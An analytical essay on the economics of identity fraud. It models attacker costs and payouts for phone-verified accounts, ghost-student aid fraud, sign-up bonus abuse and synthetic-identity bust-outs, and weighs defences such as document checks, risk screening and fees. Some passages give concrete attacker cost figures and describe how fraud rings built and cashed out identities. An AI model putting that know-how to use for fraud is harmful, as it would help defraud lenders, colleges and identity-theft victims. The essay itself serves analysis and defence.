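Prices for phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) links the fall to free or nearly free numbers from internet phone services and to short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. Between October and January, accounts verified with the internet phone numbers made up 60 to 80 percent of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled. Sellers who charged more than $150 per thousand accounts kept their prices stable.

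In January, Google blocked the free numbers. It also limited numbers from other known internet phone services, and from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. Prices returned to their earlier level.

The researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April to see how the sellers had reacted. One American carrier had supplied the numbers for 80 percent of the accounts before the restrictions, but only 12 percent of the new ones. Sellers had changed suppliers, and some used internet phone services the researchers had not seen before.

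The study had no comparison group, so something else could have moved prices in the same months. But prices fell when numbers became cheap and rose when Google removed the cheap source, which makes coincidence less likely. Google's restrictions raised the sellers' costs without ending the trade, because the sellers had already operated at the old price.

Google could act against the free phone numbers without refusing many real people. At the American carrier behind most of them, 41 percent of registrations were genuine, so blocking it would have refused about 0.7 genuine registrations for every fraudulent one. At several large Indian carriers, 98 percent were genuine, so a block would have refused 49. Sellers used more than 1,000 carriers, and the ten most abused supplied only half of the fraudulent accounts, so blocking a few carriers could not have stopped the sellers.

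### Barriers the attacker pays for once

A phone code costs the attacker something at every sign-up. Other checks take skill to defeat but cost almost nothing afterwards. The attacker can spread the one-time cost, F, over many attempts, as a seller spreads the cost of a SIM card over many codes. If each use costs a further u, the check adds

F ÷ n + u

to the cost of each of n attempts.

Suppose a phone check costs an attacker $1 every time, while a document check costs $2,000 to defeat and then $0.05 per use. These figures are invented.

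| Attempts | Phone check, cost per attempt | Document check, cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.00 | $20.05 |
| 2,105 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 10,000 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| 100,000 | $1.00 | $0.07 |

The document check keeps out people who want a few accounts but barely affects someone who wants 100,000. Selling the result to others would spread the $2,000 over even more accounts.

Readers cannot tell from a checker's false accept rate which kind of barrier it is. The FIDO Alliance's draft sorts fake documents into "species" by production method. Suppose a checker always stops 99 of 100 species and always accepts the last. If testers try all 100 equally often, its false accept rate is 1 percent, but an attacker who finds the species it accepts will pass every time.

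This difference can determine whether a slow credit scheme is profitable. In Scheme B, each application was worth about $60 after waiting and upkeep but before the cost of applying. If each fake had an independent 0.88 percent chance of passing, the rate at which fakes passed the best checker in the DHS test, an application would be worth $0.53, barely more than a $0.50 cost of applying. An attacker whose fakes always pass would earn nearly $60 per application.

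Defenders can turn an attacker's one-time cost into a recurring one. In the example, changing the document check every month would make the attacker spend the $2,000 again each time, so 1,000 attempts a month would cost $2.05 each. Defenders can also search for applications that share a Social Security number, an internet address or a device, as the Federal Reserve's experts recommend. This forces the fraudster to change these details every time.

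Login.gov now allows each person only one account verified with a document and selfie, according to *Next ConMon Meeting* (2026), a newsletter for agencies. Someone who wants a second such account therefore needs a second identity. Codes sent by post similarly require the fraudster to have an address where someone can collect them.

### AI-made documents and faces

Generative AI mainly weakens checks that judge an image. Without it, an attacker needs to produce a convincing document and a matching face for each invented person. Generative AI software can produce these images repeatedly at little extra cost, so much of the attacker's cost per use becomes a one-time cost, and that one-time cost may fall too. Deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that imitate a real or invented person, could weaken video-call checks in the same way by removing the need for someone to sit in front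 of a camera.

Checks against records are less vulnerable to better fake images. According to GAO, Login.gov compares the details on a driver's licence with the records of the state that issued it. A perfect picture of a licence for Sam, the invented copywriter, fails this test if no state has issued him one. Better images are more useful for identity theft than for synthetic identity fraud, since a real person has a record to match. They do little to reduce the cost of phone numbers, postal addresses or visits to a post office.

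Public evidence that AI is already defeating these checks is limited. In *Identity Verification*, Cruz Cain (2026) told Congress on behalf of GAO that GSA had reported suspected fraudulent accounts passing Login.gov's document-and-selfie check in a May 2025 contract change. Login.gov's anti-fraud team investigated the accounts and found signs of fraud in all of them. It expected the attempts to become much more sophisticated and warned that the risk would grow without another layer of checks. Cruz Cain did not say how many accounts there were or whether the fraudsters had used AI. GSA's *Login.gov Strengthens Service for the Public and Agency Partners* mentions only attempts that "may use artificial intelligence".

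The DHS tests do not isolate the effect of AI either. DHS obtained its fake documents through a federal investigations laboratory, so the results measure how well document checkers detect forgeries in general. The tests show that most of the checkers were weak in 2025, regardless of any effect from AI.

Federal agencies follow identity guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2017 version has three levels. The lowest requires no evidence of identity, the middle one requires evidence such as a passport or licence plus a selfie or an in-person comparison, and the highest requires the applicant to appear before trained staff. NIST published Revision 4 in 2025. *New ID type* (2026) reports that Login.gov judged itself fully aligned with Revision 4 from 31 July 2026, but an independent assessor had not yet confirmed this, and Login.gov's certification was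 still based on the previous version.

Login.gov also plans to accept mobile driver's licences, which people keep on their phones and share electronically. Applicants who use one don't send a photograph of a document, so a forged photograph doesn't help an attacker. In January 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill that would promote these licences, give states grants for secure identity systems and provide defences against deepfakes.

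### Checking everyone or only risky applicants

A defender has to weigh the fraud that a check prevents against its fees and the genuine customers it turns away. Suppose a lender is about to open 100,000 accounts and 200 of them are synthetic, which matches the 0.20 percent rate TransUnion found among new American accounts in 2024. Lenders write off fewer than 30 percent of probably synthetic accounts. If the lender writes off 30 percent and loses $8,000 on each card, the expected loss is $2,400 per synthetic account, or $480,000 in all.

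Suppose a document check costs $3, rejects 10.5 percent of genuine applicants and stops 90 percent of synthetic ones, and that each genuine customer brings $100 in profit. The 90 percent and the $100 are invented. The $3 is Login.gov's 2024 price, used because commercial prices are secret.

The lender could instead screen all applicants for $0.10 each and send only the riskiest 2,000 to the document check. A credit union told the Federal Reserve that its screening software flagged about 85 percent of synthetic applications in early tests. At that rate, the 2,000 would include 170 of the 200 synthetic applicants.

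| | Check all 100,000 | Check the riskiest 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic accounts stopped | 180 | 153 |
| Loss avoided | $432,000 | $367,200 |
| Screening fees | None | $10,000 |
| Document-check fees | $300,000 | $6,000 |
| Genuine customers refused | 10,479 | 192 |
| Profit lost on those customers | $1,047,900 | $19,200 |
| Net result | −$915,900 | $332,000 |

Extending the document check to the other 98,000 applicants would stop 27 more synthetic accounts. That would save about $65,000 but cost about $1.3 million, mostly from lost customers.

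Checking everyone else can save more than it costs when synthetic accounts are common and the loss on each is large. The Federal Reserve reports that SentiLink estimated synthetic identities could make up as much as 2.7 percent of the accounts some lenders approve. At that rate, the screening would miss 405 synthetic accounts. If lenders lost $15,000 on each written-off account, checking everyone else would save about $1.6 million for the same cost of roughly $1.3 million.

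If most refused applicants could prove their identity at a post office instead, so that the lender lost only 2 percent of genuine customers, the loss from checking everyone would fall from $915,900 to about $68,000. Cutting the fee to $1 as well would turn that loss into a gain of about $132,000, before counting the cost of the post office visits.

Fraudsters will also try to avoid whatever triggers the extra check. If the screening flagged only 40 percent of synthetic applicants, the lender would still gain about $137,000. The lender would break even if it flagged about 9 percent. Fewer people would be refused, but a disproportionate share of them would probably be recent immigrants and young adults.

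Federal policy is moving towards identity checks that depend on risk. In August 2026 the White House budget office gave agencies 240 days to assess the identity risks of their public websites, according to Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (2026). It also gave GSA and NIST a year to explore raising the level of verification with the risk of each transaction. A lender could similarly open Sam's account with a $300 limit after a record match and require a document check only when he asks for $10,000. Genuine customers who never want a larger limit would avoid the document check, which refuses one in ten genuine customers.

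## Attacks with small payouts and high volume

Scheme A, the hypothetical quick scheme, became profitable when an attempt cost less than its small expected take. The best-documented real example is in California, where fraudsters apply to the state's 116 community colleges under false or stolen names and collect student aid. College staff call these applicants "ghost students".

### Why community colleges attract fraud

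California law requires community colleges to accept any legitimate student. Applicants swear that their details are true, and many colleges do no further checks. CalMatters' *Fake student aid* reports that officials have avoided stricter rules partly because homeless students, undocumented students and young people leaving foster care may lack documents. Almost everyone applies through a single state website.

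A student enrolled in college, often in an online class, can receive a federal grant or loan. The college usually keeps the tuition and sends the rest to the student for living costs. Lurye (2025), in *California woman enrolled in college by scammers using AI to collect $9,000*, explains that low tuition leaves more of the money for the student, or a thief posing as one. In the San Francisco Bay Area, thieves collected $1,395 in the name of Wayne Chaw, who had taken coding classes at a community college ten years earlier, and a loan of more than $9,000 in the name of Heather Brady.

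### What an average application earned

In 2024 the colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications and 223,000 suspected fake enrolments, according to the Associated Press analysis that Lurye reports. They lost at least $11.1 million that they could not recover. The table divides this loss by the number of attempts at each stage. Its last two rows show how many payouts the size of Chaw's or Brady's would add up to the loss.

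| 2024 | Number | Reported loss per item |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications | 1.2 million | $9.25 |
| Suspected fake enrolments | 223,000 | $50 |
| Payouts, if each was $1,395 | About 8,000 | $1,395 |
| Payouts, if each was $9,000 | About 1,200 | $9,000 |

Based on these figures, the success rate, p, was between 0.1 and 0.7 percent of applications. According to Reason, the state chancellor's office, which oversees the colleges, told the news site CalMatters that about 0.21 percent of fraudulent students reached the payment stage in the 2023–24 financial year. That number falls within the range, but it is unclear whether it is a share of applications.

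The average application would be profitable only if it cost less than $9.25 × (1 − k), where k is the share lost in cashing out. At the 20 percent loss assumed for Scheme A, that limit is $7.40. Buying a stolen Social Security number for $1, and a phone code, a solved CAPTCHA and an email address for a total of $0.27, would leave $6.13. Since about 19 percent of applications led to an enrolment, a fraudster could spend up to $33 more on each fake student and still break even. That would buy eleven hours of work at $3 an hour, enough to answer a teacher's emails and write an assignment, but not to take a whole course.

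A fraudster paying workers $3 an hour could therefore have made a profit without much automation. At $20 an hour, each fake student would have had to take less than two hours of work to be profitable. Chatbots that write coursework reduce the hours needed, and cheap overseas labour reduces the hourly cost.

The average hides large differences between fraudsters, and the ceiling is not an estimate of what they spend. Federal investigators found that one ring at two Los Angeles colleges used at least 57 identities to take more than $1.1 million over four years, or about $275,000 a year and over $19,000 per identity. They suspected another ring of using 70 identities to take more than $1 million. Twenty rings the size of the first would account for half of the 2024 losses and leave everyone else with less than $5 per application. Some bulk applicants may well have lost money.

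### How far to trust the $9

The largest uncertainty is undetected fraud, which colleges can't report. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025) cites an investigation by the campaign group Open the Books suggesting that the true cost may be much higher. If fraudsters took ten times the reported amount, the average application earned about $92, which could have paid for a good deal of manual work.

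National figures allow a rough check on California's $50 per enrolment. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced that investigators had found more than 830,000 suspicious student aid accounts and at least $32 million in identified losses, according to KFBK's *DOJ's 'Operation Ghostbusters' Takes Aim At Massive Student Aid Scam* (2026). That is about $39 per account, close to the California figure. But officials also believe that fraudsters have stolen hundreds of millions of dollars since 2021. ABC7 News' *'Ghost students' stealing millions in financial aid from CA community colleges* (2026) puts the federal loss at more than $350 million over five years, which would be about $420 per suspicious account.

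Even the $350 million is uncertain. Olage (2026), in *How "Sharp Boys" in Nairobi Exploited America's Student Loan System*, describes it as suspicious transactions under investigation and reports that the Education Department estimated losses at almost $90 million. Fortune (2025) also reports that the department found $90 million in payments to ineligible students. The gap between these totals resembles the gap between exposure and charge-offs in lending.

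The California loss also depends on the period covered and on recoveries. ABC7 News reported losses of about $3 million in state money and $10 million in federal money for 2024, and CalMatters reported almost the same amounts for the twelve months to spring 2025. Using $13 million instead of $11.1 million raises the take to about $11 per application and $58 per enrolment.

The number of fraudulent applications is also uncertain, because the 1.2 million that colleges and the state flagged may include some real students and several attempts under one name. ABC7 News reports that 31.4 percent of 2024 applications were fraudulent, while CalMatters reports about 34 percent.

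Many of these applicants use stolen identities, not synthetic ones. Some names belong to real people like Chaw and Brady, and the Justice Department's case concerns stolen identities. Other names are obviously invented and contain numbers or punctuation marks, RealClearInvestigations reports. The published counts don't separate the two, so nobody can calculate how much money went to invented students alone. Stolen identities may well account for more of it, because a real person has records that an application can match.

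Some applicants are people rather than software. KFBK reports that fraudsters paid people to take part in online classes, and Olage describes Kenyan academic writers who did coursework for fake students for small fees. Olage's article gives few details about its sources, but college staff have met such people. A suspicious student appeared on a video call with Victor DeVore, a dean in San Diego, and had a valid-looking identity card that matched the student's face. The student's internet connection seemed to move between Nairobi and Virginia within minutes.

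### The rise to the 2025 peak

Reported losses rose much faster than the share of fake applicants.

| Period | Reported losses | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to December 2023 | About $6.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 2024 | At least $11.1 million | $0.9 million |
| January to March 2025 | About $6.5 million | $2.2 million |
| January to March 2026 | About $1.8 million | $0.6 million |

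The first row comes from *Fake student aid*. The last two come from CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid*, which reports $5.6 million in federal aid and $0.9 million in state aid for early 2025. A year later, the figures were just under $1.5 million and about $330,000, respectively.

In 2021, after classes moved online in the pandemic, the chancellor's office suspected that about 20 percent of applicants were fake, or one for every four real ones. By 2024 there was nearly one fake applicant for every two real ones. If the number of real applicants held steady, attempts somewhat less than doubled while monthly losses quadrupled, so attackers must also have earned more per attempt, either because more attempts succeeded or because payouts grew. Cheaper applications alone don't explain that. Part of the increase may come from better detection,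 which Chris Ferguson, a finance executive at the chancellor's office, thinks has inflated the reports.

Besides the loss of aid money, fraud on this scale can keep real students out of classes. Beatriz Chaidez, who runs the community college district in San José, told ABC7 News about 50-seat classes with more than 100 people on the waiting list, where perhaps six of the enrolled students were real. When Brady wanted to take a class in San Francisco after losing her job, every class was full.

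Colleges also have a weak incentive to overlook suspected fraud, because their funding depends largely on enrolment. Heather Dodge, a librarian who teaches an online course at Berkeley City College, worried about how it would look if her class shrank from 35 students to 15. She had asked students for a short introductory video, but four sent generic text instead. By the time she was sure something was wrong, she no longer had the authority to drop them.

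### Why losses fell

Losses in the first quarter of 2026 were about 72 percent lower than a year earlier, though late reports could shrink the drop. In April 2025, CalMatters counted just over $3.7 million for the first few months of that year, and the first-quarter total later reached $6.5 million. The early count may have missed a month, which would explain much of the increase. If the 2026 figure grew in the same proportion, it would reach about $3.2 million, half of the 2025 figure. So far it has grown little, to about $1.9 million in Local News Matters' *Community colleges use AI to fight fraudsters* (2026), published at the end of May.

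The colleges' new filters fit the timing best. In summer 2025 the chancellor's office negotiated a contract with the software company N2N, whose AI model flags suspicious applications. By September, about 80 colleges were using the model or planned to, according to *How California community colleges are using AI to battle financial aid fraud* (Burke, 2025). The model's signals include shared phone numbers, odd patterns of course choices and the applicant's age.

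Checking for shared phone numbers stops a fraudster from using one SIM card for many applications. But even if five applications had shared one $0.26 code, buying separate codes would add only about $0.21 to each, so the filter must work mainly by lowering the success rate. Officials told Burke that the filter catches twice as many scammers. The effect depends on the share caught before. An increase from 40 to 80 percent would cut successful attempts by two-thirds, while an increase from 10 to 20 percent would cut them by a ninth.

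The state's application website also improved its filtering. In early 2025, officials in the Los Rios district around Sacramento suspected fraud in 64 percent of the applications that passed the state's filter. In spring 2026 they flagged about 12 percent. Gabe Ross, the district's spokesperson, credits the state's filter with part of the drop but says it is hard to identify one decisive measure. Staff in Sacramento and San Diego also report fewer attempts, which is consistent with the falling success rate having made some attacks unprofitable.

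Mandatory identity checks can explain less. The Board of Governors, which sets policy for the colleges, voted in 2025 to require them for all students, but by May 2026 only about half were being checked, and the rule was not due to become binding until 1 July. The Los Angeles district began requiring almost all students to verify their identity in 2024, but fraud attempts continued, and enrolment at one of its colleges doubled during the January 2025 wildfires. Officials suspect that the fake students hoped for disaster relief. The San Diego district found potentially fraudulent students who had passed an outside company's identity check.

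The Education Department promised to screen aid applicants from autumn 2025 but did not start until April 2026, too late to affect the first quarter. In June 2025, a temporary rule required colleges to check the government identification of about 125,000 first-time aid applicants for the summer term. Jory Hadsell, a technology executive at the chancellor's office, says most of the colleges were already doing this.

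Fraudsters may also have moved to other states. Statewide figures can't rule this out, and Olage reports that the College of Southern Nevada wrote off $7.4 million in one semester, more than all of California's community colleges reported in their worst quarter. A write-off may include unpaid tuition as well as stolen aid, so the two amounts are not strictly comparable.

### The $171 million claim

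In April 2026 the Education Department announced that its identity policy had prevented more than $171 million of fraud in California, about 13 times what the colleges reported losing in the year to spring 2025. Hadsell said the policy had no effect on the colleges. Kiran Kodithala, who runs N2N, said "there's no basis for those numbers" and estimated that his software had prevented over $34 million since the previous summer. If the third of colleges that don't use the software had the same rate of fraud, the figure for the whole system would be about $51 million.

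The department may have multiplied the number of blocked applicants by the aid each could have received. Blocking 19,000 people who could each have borrowed $9,000 would give $171 million, but other checks would have stopped most of them. In 2024, at most 0.7 percent of fraudulent applications seem to have produced a payout. At that rate, blocking 19,000 applications would have prevented about 130 payouts, worth $1.2 million at $9,000 each. The department's applicants had already reached the aid stage, where the success rate is higher, so the true figure would be more than $1.2 million, though probably far below $171 million. Kodithala's estimate also calls for caution, because he sells the software.

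California has commissioned a more independent count. The California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges* describes audit 2025-119, which will try to establish how many fictitious students there were in each year since 2020 and how much aid they received. The auditors will also examine whether the anti-fraud tools worked and whether they could shut out real students. Officials first expected the findings in summer 2026. The auditor's *Reports Coming Soon* later moved the estimate to autumn, but the report had not appeared by early December.

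### The $10 fee that nobody charged

In 2025 the Board of Governors also voted to explore an application fee of up to $10. The chancellor's office has since dropped the idea because fraud was declining and other measures seemed to work.

On the 2024 figures, a $10 fee per application would have made the average fraudulent application unprofitable, because the fee exceeds the average take of $9.25 even before cash-out losses. But a fraudster who had raised the success rate by a little over a third could have covered the fee.

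The fee would probably not have made these attacks unprofitable at their 2025 peak. Fraudsters submitted 300,000 applications a quarter in 2024. If they kept that pace in early 2025, the $6.5 million they took was almost $22 per application. After a 20 percent cash-out loss and the fee, they would have kept about $7 of that. Even in 2024, the fee would not have deterred the organised rings, which took thousands of dollars per identity.

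Real students would have paid most of the application fees. If 1.2 million applications were 31.4 percent of the total, about 2.6 million were genuine, and a $10 fee on each comes to $26 million, twice the reported annual loss. The colleges would have kept that money, but the fee could have deterred some of the low-income students they exist to serve. A filter that sends only suspicious applicants to a further check avoids this problem. Refunding the fee on the first day of class would also avoid much of it, although some students can't spare $10 even for a few weeks.

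### What the remaining fraudsters do

Burke and Willis (2026) report in *Inside California community colleges' persistent struggle to stamp out financial aid fraud* that scammers still take hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. Some claim to be homeless or underage because colleges ask such students for less proof. Others use the identities of former students, or complete a full term of courses and steal aid in the next. Olage describes a similar sequence, in which a fake student first receives about $1,000, then loans of up to $10,000 after the first semester.

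These methods take more labour and waiting than bulk applications. The filters seem to have hurt the attacks that take the least effort most, leaving a smaller group of people who put more into each identity. That would also explain why losses have not fallen to zero. Local News Matters reports a loss of just under $700,000 in March 2026, compared with an average of about $600,000 for January and February.

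Colleges can respond by asking students to attend in person. In November 2026, O'Connor and McWhinney (2026) reported in *Enrollment 'Fraud Ring' Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction* that a district near San Diego had moved some online classes to the classroom. A person has to turn up repeatedly for these classes, which software can't do, but the requirement also excludes real students who work or live far away. Screening can harm real students too. Zinshteyn (2026) reported in *Some Cal State students got financial aid decisions a lot later* that some students at California State University, a separate system, received their aid decisions several weeks late because of new federal fraud protections.

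*Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the first five people charged in the Justice Department's investigation allegedly took a combined $2.9 million. McClallen (2026), in *Operation Ghostbusters*, reports five more arrests in Kenya in early December over an alleged $1.8 million. Investigators have so far seized about $750,000 in cryptocurrency. Against the $32 million of identified losses, that adds roughly two percentage points to k, too little to change the profit calculation. The prospect of prison may deter people more than the seizures do.

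### Sign-up bonuses and free trials

Sign-up bonuses are tiny, but nearly every account that gets through earns one, whereas student aid fraud has a payout of thousands of dollars and a low success rate.

In February 2022 PayPal told investors that it had found 4.5 million accounts it believed to be illegitimate, and linked them to the rewards it offered new customers. If each account earned a $10 reward and needed one American phone code, a working account would have cost the fraudster about $1.24, even using the seller whose codes worked only 21 percent of the time. The fraudster would have cleared more than $8 per account, and the rewards for all 4.5 million would have cost PayPal $45 million. PayPal also gave up its target of 750 million accounts, and its share price fell by about a quarter the next day, although it had released a weak profit forecast at the same time.

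A company can stop these attacks without an identity check by changing the conditions for the payout. If PayPal had paid the $10 only after a customer had spent $100 with established shops, a fraudster would have had to spend $100 per account and resell the goods, probably at a loss of more than $10.

Free trials of cloud computing are harder to turn into money. Providers give new customers some free computing time, and fraudsters open many accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by doing calculations. In 2022 the security company Sysdig estimated that mining one Monero coin this way would cost the provider more than $100,000, while the coin was worth about $150. At that rate, a fraudster who used up $15 of computing on a free account would earn about two cents, a cash-out loss of more than 99.8 percent.

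Mining on free trials earns the attacker about two cents an account, so it pays only if sign-up is almost free. A very cheap check can therefore be enough to stop it, and even a British phone code at $0.10 would make it unprofitable. Each account wastes $15 for the provider, and an analyst who used that loss as the payout would overestimate the attacker's income by a factor of nearly 700.

### Ten thousand car loan applications a day

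Bots can also send applications in bulk for large payouts. One auto lender faced an attack of more than 10,000 applications a day. By comparison, SentiLink's average rate for late 2025 implies about 7,400 synthetic applications a day across all of its clients, which number in the hundreds.

At $0.27 per application, submitting 10,000 applications a day costs the attacker $2,700 a day. If a successful loan yields $20,000 and the fraudster loses 40 percent of that when selling the car, one success in about 44,000 applications, or about one every four days, would cover the cost. A lender that stops 99.99 percent of these applications would still approve one a day.

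The lender also pays to screen the applications that fail. Screening 10,000 applications a day at $0.10 each costs $1,000, while a $3 document check on each would cost $30,000, eleven times what the attacker spends. But someone has to collect and resell each car, so the number of helpers may again limit the attack.

### When the payout rose instead

Fraud against American unemployment insurance did not need cheaper attempts to grow during the COVID-19 pandemic, because payouts rose while checks became weaker. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. It also created a programme for self-employed people and others without an ordinary employer, who at first could qualify largely by declaring that they had lost work.

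Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudulent claim cost $5 and had a 2 percent chance of paying $300 a week for ten weeks. The expected payout was $60. The supplement triples the total payment to $9,000, and if weaker checks also triple the success rate to 6 percent, the expected payout rises to $540. The change in policy therefore adds $480 to the attacker's expected profit per claim, compared with the $5 that free applications would have added.

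GAO estimated in 2023 that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. That total covers every kind of fraud, including stolen identities and people who claimed benefits in their own names while working. By comparison, reported fraud at California's community colleges has stayed below 1 percent of the aid they distribute, even in the worst months.

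In *How California Leads the Nation in Preventing Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*, the State of California blames federal officials for rushing out the programmes and ignoring safeguards. The page is openly partisan, but the Labor Department's inspector general also found that the department had not adequately addressed the risk. The state also says it prevented more than $125 billion of identity-theft fraud, about as much as GAO estimates fraudsters stole in the whole country. Like the Education Department's $171 million, that figure may overstate the losses avoided, because a blocked claim would not necessarily have been paid.

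## Slow credit schemes with large payouts

The average fraudulent application to a California community college earned about $9, so even a small extra cost could make it unprofitable. A bust-out can take tens of thousands of dollars in the name of one invented person, usually after months or years of on-time payments. Applications make up little of a bust-out's cost, and far more comes from maintaining the identity, waiting, and turning credit into cash.

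### One identity from deposit to bust-out

Chris Jepsen, a product manager at a Canadian credit bureau, describes the usual course of these schemes in Equifax Canada's *The Invisible Threat* (2026). A customer with no credit history may get a card with a $500 limit by paying a $500 deposit. After months of on-time payments, the lender may stop requiring the deposit, and other lenders start to offer credit. Once the credit score passes 650 or 700, personal loans and car finance become available. The build-up can take up to two years, and an organised ring may run hundreds of identities at once.

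Suppose Sam, the invented copywriter, ends up with four cards, each with a $7,000 limit. His $28,000 of credit is close to the average loss of $29,000 per identity in the 2013 American case. The other figures in his accounts are invented.

| Item | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ten applications at $5 | −$50 | First months |
| Deposit on the first card | $500, returned after a year | First year |
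| Upkeep at $40 a month | −$960 | Two years |
| Bust-out on four cards | $28,000 | End of year two |
| Lost in cashing out (40%) | −$11,200 | End of year two |
| Cash left | $15,790 | |

The $40 a month covers a share of a postal address ($10), half an hour of labour ($10) and the loss on goods that the fraudster buys with Sam's card and resells ($20). The fraudster also has to pay each card bill on time, even if the goods have not sold yet. If applications were free, the fraudster would have 0.3 percent more cash left at the end.

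Most identities never reach the bust-out. If one in five does, and the failures cost just as much to maintain, the expected take is $3,360 per identity. That is worth $1,493 today to someone who could earn 50 percent a year elsewhere. Applications and upkeep cost $1,010, and going without the $500 deposit for a year costs another $250, which leaves a profit of $233. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

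| Change | Profit per identity started |
|---|---|
| None | $233 |
| Applications become free | $283 |
| Software does all the labour | $473 |
| Cash-out loss falls from 40% to 20% | $731 |
| Build-up takes one year instead of two | $1,460 |
| Credit limits double, or twice as many identities survive | $1,727 |

Making applications free raises profit by about a fifth, and the increase is that large only because waiting and failure have already removed most of the profit. Halving the wait adds almost 25 times as much.

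### What 7,000 identities required

Court documents in the 2013 case quantify several of these costs. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Eighteen People Charged in International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* (2013), the ring shortened the build-up by using sham companies to send the credit bureaus false payment histories for invented people who supposedly owned or worked for them. Some members also created false credit lines and sold them to others in the ring, who attached them to their own identities to get higher limits.

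The ring obtained more than 25,000 cards. Even if each card had taken ten applications at $5 apiece, the applications would have cost $1.25 million, about 0.6 percent of the $200 million that lenders and businesses lost. At $0.27 apiece, they would have cost $67,500. The ring spent millions of dollars on postal addresses and on credit reports for its invented customers. Each address served about four identities, so doubling the number of identities would have required renting many more addresses, however cheap the applications were.

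The need to cash out also constrained the ring. When card processors suspected fraud, they closed the sham companies' terminals, and the ring had to set up new companies and apply for new terminals. Several jewellers in Jersey City also rang up sham sales and split the proceeds. The prosecutors don't give the proportions, but an even split would have made k at least 50 percent on those sales. One jeweller had to forfeit $411,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Jewelry Store Owner Sentenced To Two Years In Prison*.

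Investigators traced $60 million through 169 bank accounts, an average of about $355,000 per account. Much of that money left the accounts as cash. The other $140 million of losses may have gone into goods or through accounts that investigators did not find.

### Twelve years and 1,072 applications

The IRS's *Federal grand jury indicts Pittsford father and son* (2026) describes allegations against a group near Rochester, New York. It gives both the number of applications and the money lost, which is a rarer combination. Between about 2012 and July 2024, the group allegedly combined real Social Security numbers, often children's, with invented details and sent banks about 1,072 online card applications. The banks lost $2,257,697.

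That is $2,106 per application, including any that the banks refused, or about 230 times the California average. If cashing out cost 40 percent, the group kept roughly $1,260 per application. Yet it sent fewer than two applications a week, so the cost of applying can't have limited the number it sent.

The average per application may be too high, because investigators were more likely to find applications that led to losses. But even if the group had sent ten times as many applications as investigators found, the average would still be $211, far more than an application costs.

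A shortage of places to spend the money may have limited the group more. It allegedly rented apartments to receive the cards, then used the cards at large retailers and its own shops. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Pittsford father and son facing multiple fraud and ID theft charges*, it also used 32 cards to pay about $163,000 in tax on three properties between 2016 and 2022. Paying a bill that the owner owes anyway is an almost perfect way to cash out, with k close to zero, but these tax bills could absorb only about $23,000 a year.

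The group apparently skipped most of the credit build-up. Almost none of the cards had any valid payments, and the indictment alleges that false cheques briefly raised the spending limits. The case shows that a bust-out can be limited by something other than the time it takes to build credit.

The father pleaded guilty in August 2026 to misprision of a felony (concealing a crime he knew about), but not to the fraud itself, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Pittsford Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in Credit Card Scam* (2026). The charges against his son were still allegations at that point.

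A smaller case on Long Island had a higher payout per identity. Newsday reported that about 20 identities allegedly brought in more than $1 million, or roughly $50,000 each. Prosecutors charged 13 people, so the average was less than $80,000 per person before costs.

### What automation can and cannot shorten

Four things besides money limit a bust-out: elapsed time, credit limits, the people who turn credit into cash, and the risk of arrest.

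Building a record of 24 monthly payments takes 24 months, even if software makes the payments. Software can let one person manage 200 identities instead of 50. After two years, that would mean four times as many bust-outs a year. But on Sam's terms, 200 identities would tie up $100,000 in deposits and cost $8,000 a month to maintain, or $6,000 if software did all the labour.

TransUnion disagrees, writing in its guide for businesses that building a credible synthetic identity used to take research, patience and manual upkeep, and that AI has removed this constraint. Software can plausibly do the research and upkeep, but it can make a lender raise a credit limit sooner only by making the identity look like a better customer. TransUnion's own figures also give some reason to doubt its claim, since exposure to synthetic identities fell in 2025 and the first half of 2026. But a two-year build-up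 that began in 2025 would not pay out until 2027, so it is too early to rule out a later rise in losses.

Credit limits are the lenders' decision. Automation affects them only indirectly, for instance by helping a fraudster apply to more lenders.

The people who cash out are the hardest to replace. A jeweller who accepts sham sales supplies a shop, a bank account and a card terminal, and risks prison. Software could prepare the paperwork for a new company, but a real person usually has to be named on its bank account unless an invented identity can pass the bank's checks.

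Prison terms depend little on the amount stolen. The leader of the $200 million ring received 80 months (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Leader Of International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam Sentenced*), while a Georgia man received 94 months for his part in a scheme that cost banks $1.9 million (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Georgia Man Sentenced to Over 7½ Years in Prison*). The Georgia man had also pleaded guilty to aggravated identity theft, which carries a mandatory two-year sentence. Helpers can receive much shorter sentences. The last two of the ring's 22 defendants received six months and one year (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two Men Sentenced To Prison In International $200 Million Credit Card Fraud*).

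The risk of arrest therefore works partly like a fixed cost. Suppose a fraudster has a 5 percent chance of arrest each year and would pay $400,000 to avoid the consequences. The risk then costs $20,000 a year. That is $200 per identity for someone who creates 100 identities a year, which would take most of Sam's $233 profit, but only $20 per identity for someone who creates 1,000. Automation could thus weaken the deterrent by allowing each person to run more identities, unless the extra addresses and shops make an arrest more likely.

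### Stolen identities skip the wait

A thief who applies in the name of a real nurse gets the credit record she has spent years building. If a card yields $8,000 and cashing out costs 40 percent, the thief breaks even with one success in 960 applications at $5 each, or one in 9,600 at $0.50. Cheaper applications can lead to more payouts within weeks. A drop in the cost of applying should therefore help thieves who use stolen identities more than those who use invented ones.

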